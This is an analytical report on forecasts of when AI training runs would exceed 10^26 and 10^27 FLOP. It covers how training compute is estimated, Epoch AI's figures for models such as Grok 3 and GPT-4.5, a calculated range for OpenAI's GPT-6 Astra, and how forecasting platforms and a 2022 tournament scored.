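# Forecasts of when AI training runs would pass GPT-4's scale, and how they fared

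## Training compute, the two thresholds and how a forecast is scored

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers have made large language models, which learn by predicting text, more capable in large part by increasing their training compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, according to outside estimates.

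From 2023 to 2025, people forecast, or implied, when a single training run would pass 10^26 FLOP and then 10^27. Some gave probabilities on forecasting platforms, while others extrapolated a past growth rate or counted the chips and power due to come online. A few ran the companies that would do the training. As of October 2026, many of these forecasts have come due. Forecasters who missed may have misjudged how fast companies could build, how much they could spend, or how they would choose to use their machines.

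### The arithmetic of a training run

Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders reconstruct it. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a public database of AI models, sets out its methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. When someone knows the hardware and how long it ran, the total is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

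Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50% for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and the network. Breakdowns lower it further. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a study for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, assumes that each network link lasts five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 chips has so many links that the first failure would still come after about 26 minutes.

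The essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4's reported cluster at about 24,000 A100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips of that generation, each running at up to 0.3×10^15 FLOP/s. The cluster's peak speed would be 7.2×10^18 FLOP/s, or about 2.5×10^18 FLOP/s at 35% utilisation. At the lower speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 40 million seconds, or 460 days.

The next generation of chip, the H100, has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Patel and Nishball reported that AI companies were reaching 40% utilisation on very large runs in 16-bit arithmetic. At that utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s delivers 4×10^19 FLOP/s and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

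| Cluster | Speed after utilisation | Days to 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | Days to 10^26 | Days to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 A100s at 35% | 2.5×10^18 FLOP/s | 96 | 460 | 4,600 |
| 100,000 H100s at 40% | 4×10^19 FLOP/s | 6 | 29 | 290 |

A company could run the older cluster for 460 days, but a rival that waited a year for the newer cluster and then trained for 29 days would finish about two months sooner. Long runs also slow research. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) identifies the real limit on scale as the need to finish a run soon enough for people to learn from it and change the design. In practice, then, passing 10^26 took a new cluster, so forecasting the crossing largely meant forecasting when somebody would have one.

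About 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation can perform 10^26 FLOP, so the cluster did not need 100,000 chips. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes about 290,000 H100s, or fewer chips of a faster kind. Such capacity existed by late 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, which comes to 10^27 FLOP in about two months. Much of the scoring depends on whether anyone actually used a site like that to train one model for two months.

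Training compute also depends on the format of the numbers, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. On Patel and Nishball's figures, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 6×10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, compared with about 3.5×10^26 in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI counts operations without adjusting for format, and when a developer does not report the format, its researchers often have to guess, which can put the estimate off by nearly a factor of two.

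When a developer publishes the sizes of a model and its dataset, a better way to estimate training compute is to count the operations directly. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Working backwards through the model to correct it takes about four more, so the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Meta stated.

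The weakest method estimates compute from test scores. Researchers fit a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute they know, then use it to estimate the compute of a model whose developer has disclosed nothing. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5×10^26 from test scores alone may therefore not have passed 10^26.

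### GPT-4 as the baseline

The figure for GPT-4's training compute is an outside estimate. OpenAI withheld the hardware and training compute from its technical report, citing competition and safety, in a passage quoted on the reference page *GPT-4*. Epoch AI's estimate in its table *Compute-intensive models* is 2.1×10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25, and Epoch AI calls it rough. Patel and Nishball give 2.15×10^25 FLOP.

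The two estimates may well share a source, so their close totals are less reassuring than they would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that it relied on secondhand reporting for GPT-4's hardware and training time, and SemiAnalysis was a main source of such reporting. The inputs differ more than the totals do. Epoch's table lists 25,000 A100s, while Patel and Nishball give about 20,000 running for 90 to 100 days, which implies utilisation of 40% or a little more. Even with fewer chips at higher utilisation, reaching 10^26 would have taken more than 400 days, so the case for a new cluster does not depend on the exact chip count.

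On the central estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 10^26 FLOP is about 5 times GPT-4 and 10^27 FLOP about 50 times. The 90% interval puts the first multiple between 2 and 12. This uncertainty has little effect on a forecast stated in FLOP, but company leaders tend to state theirs as multiples of GPT-4. Converting "a hundred times GPT-4" into FLOP carries over the full uncertainty in GPT-4's compute, up to a factor of 2.6.

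### Why forecasters watched 10^26

The 10^26 threshold had legal force for a while. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to tell the federal government about ongoing and planned training, who held the trained models and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the Secretary defined which models the rule covered, it applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

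A second threshold in the same section applied to clusters of machines in a single data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second each, 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold, which is the size of the cluster in the second calculation above.

Forecasters had a round number with an official definition, and the obvious question was when a company would first cross it. The definition did not distinguish pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict data, from post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour and, in recent models, its reasoning. It also did not mention number formats. Because the order had companies report to the government, a company could cross the threshold without the public learning of it.

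President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its 10^26 threshold thus lapsed four weeks before xAI released Grok 3, the first publicly known model to exceed that level by Epoch AI's estimates. The higher figure, 10^27, is the next factor of ten and was not part of the order's reporting rule.

### How a forecast is scored

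The error of a forecast that names a date is the number of months between that date and the crossing date. The crossing date is the day a developer publicly released the first model that outside researchers credibly estimate to exceed the threshold. Forecasts often give only a year, in which case the error is zero if the crossing falls within that year and is otherwise measured from the nearer end of the year. If the range of a compute estimate extends both above and below the threshold, the crossing is only probable, and every score based on it is provisional.

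When a forecast predicts the size of a training run, its error is measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Suppose someone predicted a run of 10^27 FLOP by a certain date, and the largest known run by then was 2×10^26 FLOP. The forecast was five times too high, and the base-10 logarithm of five is about 0.7, so it missed by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. With logarithms, a forecast five times too high and one five times too low have errors of the same size, which would not be true if the error were the difference in FLOP.

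Small errors in forecasts of a training run's size deserve little weight, because estimates of the actual size are uncertain. Epoch AI puts a range of a factor of three either way, or about half an order of magnitude, on even its best grade of estimates, labelled "Confident". The range for its middle grade is a factor of ten. Unless the developer disclosed the total compute, a miss of 0.3 orders of magnitude could be an error in the estimate rather than in the forecast.

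Given a growth rate, an error in size can be converted into an error in date, and vice versa. *Slowdown After 2028* has the raw speed of the largest training systems growing about 3.55 times a year, or 0.55 orders of magnitude. At that pace, growth of half an order of magnitude, roughly a factor of three, takes about eleven months. A forecast that is three times too high is therefore making much the same mistake as one that is a year too early.

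Many forecasters also state an interval, which is scored by whether it contained the outcome. One success proves little, because a wide enough interval will contain almost any outcome, so the width should be reported with the result. A set of 90% intervals should contain the outcome about nine times in ten. That is hard to check here because there are only two thresholds, and forecasts of the same crossing tend to succeed or fail together. If twenty forecasters all missed Grok 3 by a year, that would be much closer to one test than to twenty.

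Probability forecasts are graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave an 80% chance to a run above 10^26 by a deadline scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

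All of these scores depend on which moment counts as the crossing, such as the end of training or the model's release. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, and released it on 14 March 2023, at least ten weeks after pretraining ended. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 training spending, it assumed a delay of about three months between training and release, which it described as a rough rule.

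An invented 100-day training run starts on 15 September 2024 and ends on 24 December, and the developer releases the model on 24 March 2025. A forecaster who named 1 January 2025 was three and a half months late if the crossing is dated to the start of training, eight days late if it is dated to the end, and nearly three months early if it is dated to the release. Another forecaster, who gave 80% to a crossing before the end of 2024, scores 0.04 if the end of training counts and 0.64 if the release does.

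Forecasts are scored against a model's release date by default, because outsiders can usually verify it and because Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* dates models by publication, announcement or release. When Epoch knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which can be six months off. Using the release date is also a little unfair to some forecasters. Someone who counts chips is predicting when a run could start, and a chief executive who describes a model already in training has not promised a launch date. Where the end of training is known, this report gives it alongside the release date, and a forecast that misses on one date but not the other counts as a weak miss.

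Training compute here means the compute used in a model's final training run, including both pretraining and post-training but not earlier experiments or abandoned attempts. By this definition, a model with 8×10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 3×10^25 FLOP of post-training exceeds 10^26 FLOP, which it would not if only pretraining counted.

A forecast whose date still lies ahead is not scored, however likely or unlikely it now looks. If the date has passed and no known model has crossed the threshold, only a minimum error can be given. For example, a forecast of January 2026 for an event still unseen in October 2026 is at least nine months early, and that figure grows each month. The true error could be smaller if a developer crossed the threshold in secret. For the same reason, missing information does not count as a "no". When nobody can credibly tell which side of the threshold a large model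 falls on, a probability about it stays unscored unless the question's own rules settled the matter, in which case the Brier score follows those rules.

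## What was reported about runs above 10^26 and 10^27 operations

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and it is the first model that outside researchers credibly place above 10^26 FLOP. For 10^27, nobody had published an estimate of similar quality for any model by October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, may have passed that mark, but OpenAI has disclosed only some of the numbers that would settle it.

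Almost every public compute figure for models of this size comes from Epoch AI. It graded the estimates in its main table as high-precision, low-precision or speculative, and this section gives those grades where they exist.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Who estimated it | How | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Epoch AI | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements | High-precision |
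| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 3.4×10^25 | Epoch AI | Anthropic's description of the cost | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | Epoch AI | Benchmark scores | Low-precision, and probably too low |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Epoch AI | Comparison with smaller Claude models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5×10^26 | Epoch AI | Rounded summary figure | No grade |
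| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 5×10^25 | Epoch AI | Inference from OpenAI's use of a smaller model | Rough |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 6×10^26 to 1.8×10^27 | Calculated below | Number of chips and an assumed length of run | A range only |

### How Epoch AI made the estimates

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the sizes of the model and its dataset, but developers of the biggest models no longer publish those sizes. The method has therefore produced no estimate above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's table. Its largest estimate there is 5.2×10^25 FLOP, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time.

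Hardware and training time are the next best evidence, and even a fairly open developer tends to leave gaps. OpenAI reported that it trained one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is a day's work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI had to assume the number format (16-bit) and the utilisation (30%) to get a total:

2,500 chip-days × 125×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds per day = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

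The training compute estimated from the same disclosure is two-thirds higher at 50% utilisation, the top of the usual range, than at 30%. For the models in the table above, outsiders often have to guess the number of chip-days too.

When a developer discloses neither sizes nor hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves relating scores to compute and takes the median of the estimates from different benchmarks. In tests on models with known totals, the curves gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0×10^24, and 2.6×10^25 for the largest Llama 3 model, when it was 3.8×10^25. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. None of the models tested used more than 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so nobody has checked the method at the scale where forecasters most need it.

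Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. This is one reason 8 of the 33 models in its table, including o1, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure.

### Grok 3 and the date of the first crossing

The figure of 4.6×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 is based on training time, the hardware available to xAI, and statements by the company and its founder, Elon Musk. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 133 days to perform that many operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is long for a training run but not unusual.

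If "high-precision" means the factor-of-three range that Epoch AI attaches to its current top grade, there is a 90% probability that Grok 3's true total was between 1.5×10^26 and 1.4×10^27 operations. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Grok 3 fell short of 10^26 is about 1%. A run at the upper end of the range would have taken the same cluster more than a year, so that end is weak evidence of an early crossing of 10^27.

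Epoch AI has published two dates for Grok 3. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates it to February 2025 and names it as the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's model profile, *Grok 3*, gives 9 April 2025, probably because xAI opened the model to outside programmers around then. The February date is the right one for scoring forecasts because the public could already use Grok 3 that month. Using the April date would make the crossing seven weeks later.

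The February date would hold even if xAI's Grok 3 had fallen short of 10^26 operations, because OpenAI released the next candidate, GPT-4.5, ten days later. An earlier crossing that went unnoticed is harder to rule out. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported the belief that no model in its data had passed 10^26. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is estimated from its benchmark scores at 3.8×10^25. It would have reached 10^26 only if that estimate were too low by a factor of 2.6, which is a larger error than the method's average but within its range.

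Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro has no compute figure, but Google first offered it in early February 2025, so even if it crossed the threshold, the date of the first crossing would move by less than two weeks. OpenAI's o1 came out in 2024, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, so the question is again how much compute GPT-4o took. Unless OpenAI used far more compute on GPT-4o than its scores suggest, the first crossing was still in February 2025.

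It is less certain when xAI finished training Grok 3. Epoch AI's rule of thumb of three months between training and release would put it in mid-November 2024, while a lag of one month would put it in mid-January 2025. The rule can be wrong by months. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training "in August or so" of 2022, about seven months before its release. A forecast of a run above 10^26 operations by the end of 2024 therefore missed by seven weeks if judged by Grok 3's release date, but may have been right if judged by when training ended.

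### Whether GPT-4.5 also passed 10^26

Epoch AI's published figures for GPT-4.5 are inconsistent. Its table lists 6.4×10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold. Given the benchmark method's average error, and again assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the benchmark scores alone imply about a one-in-three chance that the true total exceeded 10^26.

There is also reason to think the method underestimated GPT-4.5's training compute. The researchers fitted their curves to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. If a very large model uses its compute poorly, it will score like a smaller, more efficient one, and the curve will give it the smaller model's compute total. GPT-4.5 seems to be such a model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of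 Anthropic's smaller models.

GPT-4.5's cost suggests a higher total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining. It also reports that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and Epoch expects that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less. Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or about 10^18 operations per dollar, and at that price $200 million buys 2×10^26. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 earlier and probably paid more per operation, but it would have had to pay twice Grok 4's price for the total to be 10^26, and more than three times Grok 4's price for the total to match the figure in the table.

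Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who explained that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so the team had to train it across several. They were "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4 is about 2×10^26 FLOP, the same as the higher estimate, which was based on cost. But Tootoonchian was describing an aim, and he may have meant a tenfold gain that included better algorithms as well as more operations. Even so, 2×10^26 is a better guess than 6.4×10^25, and GPT-4.5 probably passed the 10^26 threshold.

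Whether GPT-4.5 passed 10^26 operations hardly affects the date of the first crossing by any company, because the two releases were ten days apart. It matters more for a forecast about OpenAI, because if GPT-4.5 stayed below 10^26, OpenAI's first crossing came with a later model, possibly more than a year afterwards.

### Claude and GPT-5

Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold but is poor evidence that the model crossed it. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took between 1×10^25 and 4×10^25 FLOP. It reasoned that Anthropic may have scaled up from there to Claude Sonnet 4 and that Opus 4 is the larger model of its generation, and concluded that Opus 4 probably took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26, lower than the estimate Epoch AI entered, so its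 reasoning implies about even odds of a crossing. Epoch AI now gives estimates graded "speculative" an error band of a factor of 31 either way, which here would run from below GPT-4's total to above 10^27.

Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. It told this to Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, after he published a piece on the new models of February 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded the statement. Epoch AI used the cost to estimate that training took between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP. At Grok 4's price per operation, $30 million buys 3×10^25 operations, close to the 3.4×10^25 in the table.

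Anthropic's statement also shows that models of similar standing can differ greatly in training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out within ten days of each other and competed for the same users, but by the estimates above, the largest training run used more than ten times the compute of the smallest.

Many people expected GPT-5 to come near 10^27 operations. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before it, and Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's rough estimate is a twentieth of that, or 5×10^25, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In September 2025 Epoch AI's researchers judged it "very likely" that GPT-4.5 had used more compute than GPT-5. This suggests they had come to believe that GPT-4.5 used at least 10^26, because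 their earlier estimate of 6.4×10^25 was only 28% above their figure for GPT-5, a difference well within the error of either estimate.

### The public record on 10^27

On 17 September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND, opened *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 operations before June 2027. Its background section lists Grok 4 as the largest model to that date, at 5×10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. It is therefore unlikely that any publicly known run passed 10^27 operations before the autumn of 2025.

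Epoch AI's summary page listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026 and again on 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Taken literally, the entry means that no known run had exceeded Grok 4 in more than a year. Grok 4's estimated compute is only 9% above Grok 3's, a difference too small to measure with these methods, so the largest published estimate had barely increased since February 2025.

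The entry may be out of date. Epoch AI had updated parts of the page, which links to survey data from July 2026, but not others. The page counts more than 3,200 models in the institute's database, while Epoch AI elsewhere puts the number at over 3,700. According to the same summary, training compute at the frontier grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a run of 5×10^26 operations in July 2025 would have been followed by one of about 3×10^27 by September 2026. Either growth had slowed sharply, or companies had carried out larger runs that outsiders could not measure.

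Epoch AI's longer table does not show which of these explanations is right, because it stops in mid-2025 and lacks even Grok 4 and GPT-5. Missing figures were already common in 2023, when, by Epoch AI's count, 44 of 70 notable new models had a compute estimate. Epoch AI expects the largest models of any period to be publicly known, which is probably right, but people can know of a model for years without learning how much compute its training used. The summary page shows only that Epoch AI had not listed a larger figure there by late September 2026.

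### A range for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has disclosed more about GPT-6 Astra than about most of its recent models. At the launch on 3 September 2026, the company said Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (chips used for training, such as the H100) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman gave Stratechery the same number, calling Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

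Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, identified the chips as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", the generation after the H100. He must have been counting GPUs, although PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) takes the figure as a count of server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and draw 14 gigawatts, many times the power of any existing AI data centre.

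Each chip of this generation has a peak speed of about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation, the cluster's speed is

100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 FLOP/s

and it reaches 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. In 8-bit arithmetic the time falls to 58 days, or to 66 days at the 35% utilisation that SemiAnalysis reported for that format.

OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run lasted. The totals for several possible lengths, in FLOP, are as follows.

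| Length of run | 16-bit at 30% utilisation | 16-bit at 40% | 8-bit at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3.9×10^26 | 5.2×10^26 | 9.1×10^26 |
| 90 days | 5.8×10^26 | 7.8×10^26 | 1.4×10^27 |
| 120 days | 7.8×10^26 | 1.0×10^27 | 1.8×10^27 |
| 150 days | 9.7×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 | 2.3×10^27 |

The only published duration is 90 to 120 days, which the Argentine news site Infobae gives without a source in *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). The article's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion assumes the same duration, so it isn't separate support. Multiplying 100,000 GPUs by 90 days at $2.50 an hour gives $540 million, and 120 days at $3.50 gives just over $1 billion. The duration is still reasonable, since GPT-4's run was about as long.

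On 12 March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that the company was "training right now on the first site in Abilene" what he expected to be the best model in the world. Abilene is the Texas site where OpenAI later trained Astra. Altman did not name the model, but *GPT 6*, a page that collects reports about GPT-6, includes the remark with a note that he was probably describing that model. The remark helps in estimating how long Astra's training took only if he meant Astra. In that case, the 175 days between his remark and the release were enough for a run of 116 days and some weeks of safety testing.

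Training runs have a practical limit on length. Hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow, so a long enough run will be overtaken by one that starts later with better equipment. Epoch AI modelled this trade-off and put the limit at roughly nine months. A nine-month run on 100,000 of these chips would use 2.3×10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, but there is no evidence that OpenAI trained for that long.

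Whether a run of 90 to 120 days passes 10^27 operations depends mostly on the number format. Every total in the 8-bit column for runs of that length is above 10^27, while in 16-bit arithmetic only the longest run at the higher utilisation passes it, and barely. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit could by itself put Astra above 10^27.

The range is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests. OpenAI used "more than" 100,000 GPUs, and 120,000 would raise every total by a fifth. But it may not have used all of them throughout the run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, takes up a large part of the training of recent models. While a model is generating its attempts, the chips usually run well below the utilisation of pretraining. If OpenAI split a 100-day run evenly between 8-bit pretraining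 at 35% utilisation and 16-bit reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be 8.6×10^26 FLOP, just short of the 10^27 threshold.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the run started from scratch, either. Stratechery's interviewer asked whether Astra was "a new pre-train", and Brockman replied that the company was not discussing internal details. If OpenAI built Astra on a model it had already pretrained, the total should include the compute used for that earlier model, because Epoch AI counts a pretrained base as part of a model's training compute.

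Astra's training run therefore probably used between 5×10^26 and 2×10^27 operations. OpenAI could settle whether it passed 10^27 by publishing the run's duration, number format and utilisation.

### Other candidates for the first run above 10^27

Anthropic is not known to have published a training compute total for Claude Mythos, nor Google for Gemini 4, xAI for Grok 5 or OpenAI for GPT-5.5. The available figures are guesses of varying quality.

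The most detailed guesses concern Anthropic. The forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory and speed of the available hardware and the pretraining compute that companies probably had. Using similar reasoning, online commentators estimate about 1.3×10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. These figures assume that Anthropic built roughly the largest model that its hardware could serve to users at a reasonable speed. OpenAI recently did otherwise with GPT-5, so the compute guess is not credible enough to use for scoring.

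The post's title states a second guess, that Claude Opus 4.8 shares its pretraining run with Opus 4.0. If that is right, the Opus releases from mid-2025 onwards were mostly further post-training of one model, and Mythos was Anthropic's next large run. Epoch AI adds an entry for each new training run but not for further post-training of an existing model, so a dozen versions may count as only one threshold crossing.

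If Brockman is right that Astra was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, then GPT-5.5 and its predecessors used at most that many. On 100,000 H100s, 10^27 FLOP would have taken 290 days in 16-bit arithmetic, which is too long to be practical for the models OpenAI trained on that generation of chips. On the newer chips it would have taken 116 days, so GPT-5.5 could have passed 10^27 before Astra, but only with a run nearly as large as Astra's.

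Several companies had enough computing power for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI describes a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as having the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation the whole site could perform 10^27 FLOP in 41 days, although it was smaller when Anthropic trained Mythos, and companies also need such sites to answer users' questions. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 site to have more than double the capacity of Microsoft's Atlanta site by the end of 2026, enough for about 10^27 FLOP a month. Huang has said that OpenAI's next run will use 400,000 GPUs, though Infobae notes that he gave no date. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, that many chips would pass 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, so such a run would exceed the threshold under almost any assumption about its duration or number format.

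As of October 2026, no training run is publicly confirmed to have passed 10^27 operations. The crossing date would be 3 September 2026 if Astra's total proves high enough, or June 2026 if Mythos 5's does. The choice between these dates makes little difference to early forecasts. A forecast of January 2026 was about five months early if Mythos 5 crossed and eight months early if Astra did. A forecast of "by the end of 2026" can't be scored until a developer discloses more or the year ends.

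## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and expert tournaments

In the months before GPT-4's release in March 2023, forecasters generally underestimated the size of the largest training runs of the next few years, in one case by a factor of 17. Later crowd forecasts were much closer, but by then forecasters had seen GPT-4, and some had also seen Grok 3.

Most of the evidence comes from Metaculus, a website that combines people's probabilities or ranges into a community forecast. The rest comes from a 2022 tournament, a forecasting platform at RAND, and Manifold, where people trade shares in predictions for play money and the price serves as a probability. The table lists the forecasts of size and cost that can be compared with an outcome. Some outcomes are ranges because they depend on which run counts or how one measures its cost.

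| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Quantity | Median | Outcome | Error (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (43 people) | 2021 or later | Largest run by a date before GPT-4 | 1.5×10^24 FLOP | 1.2×10^24 | 0.1 too high |
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | Cost of the largest run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $60 million to $460 million | 0.2 to 1.1 too low |
| Experts | October 2022 | Cost of the largest run by end of 2024 | $60 million | $60 million to $460 million | 0 to 0.9 too low |
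| Professionals | By February 2023 | Largest run by end of 2023 | 6.5×10^24 FLOP | 2.1×10^25 to 5×10^25 | 0.5 to 0.9 too low |
| Public | By February 2023 | Largest run by end of 2023 | 1.3×10^25 FLOP | 2.1×10^25 to 5×10^25 | 0.2 to 0.6 too low |
| Professionals | By February 2023 | Largest run by end of 2025 | 2.9×10^25 FLOP | 5×10^26 | 1.2 too low |
| Public | By February 2023 | Largest run by end of 2025 | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 5×10^26 | 0.9 too low |
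| Public | Probably after March 2023 | Largest run by end of 2023 | 2×10^25 FLOP | 2.1×10^25 to 5×10^25 | 0 to 0.4 too low |
| Public (17 people) | June 2023 or later | Cost of the most expensive run of 2023 | $128 million | $178 million | 0.1 too low |
| Public | 2025, after Grok 3 | Largest run by end of 2025 | 5×10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 | 0 |

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, and 89 experts, most of them in AI or existential risk. They worked in teams and could revise their forecasts after hearing one another's arguments. One question was how much anyone would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to Hadshar, who analysed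 the results with the organisers.

Several teams thought spending had stalled. One said training costs had stayed at around $10 million for a few years. Another calculated that the old trend would have put the largest run of 2021 at $200 million to $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million. Forecasters also pointed to cost cutting at Meta and Google, and to a shortage of training data. Research on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, had suggested that developers were building models too large for the data they had, and one team inferred that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla".

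According to Brockman, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, halfway through the tournament. The participants could not have known what the training cost, so their evidence about spending was already out of date.

Those with higher forecasts tended to follow Ajeya Cotra, who predicted in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that companies would scale up quickly until they reached the limits of their budgets. Cotra forecast that the most expensive run by 2025 would cost $1 billion. The experts' initial forecasts were well above the superforecasters', but the experts lowered theirs during the discussions, which moved them further from the eventual answer.

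How far the forecasts missed depends on which spending estimate is used. Hadshar compares them with $60 million for the largest reasonable run of 2023, a figure taken from a model by Epoch AI. By that estimate, spending had reached the experts' median a year early, and the superforecasters were 0.2 orders of magnitude too low. Metaculus later settled on $178 million for the most expensive run of 2023, which raises the experts' error to 0.5 orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' to 0.7. Grok 3 was probably in or just past training at the end of 2024. At Grok 4's price per operation, it would have cost about $460 million, 13 times the superforecasters' median. They had given spending only a 5% chance of exceeding about $70 million.

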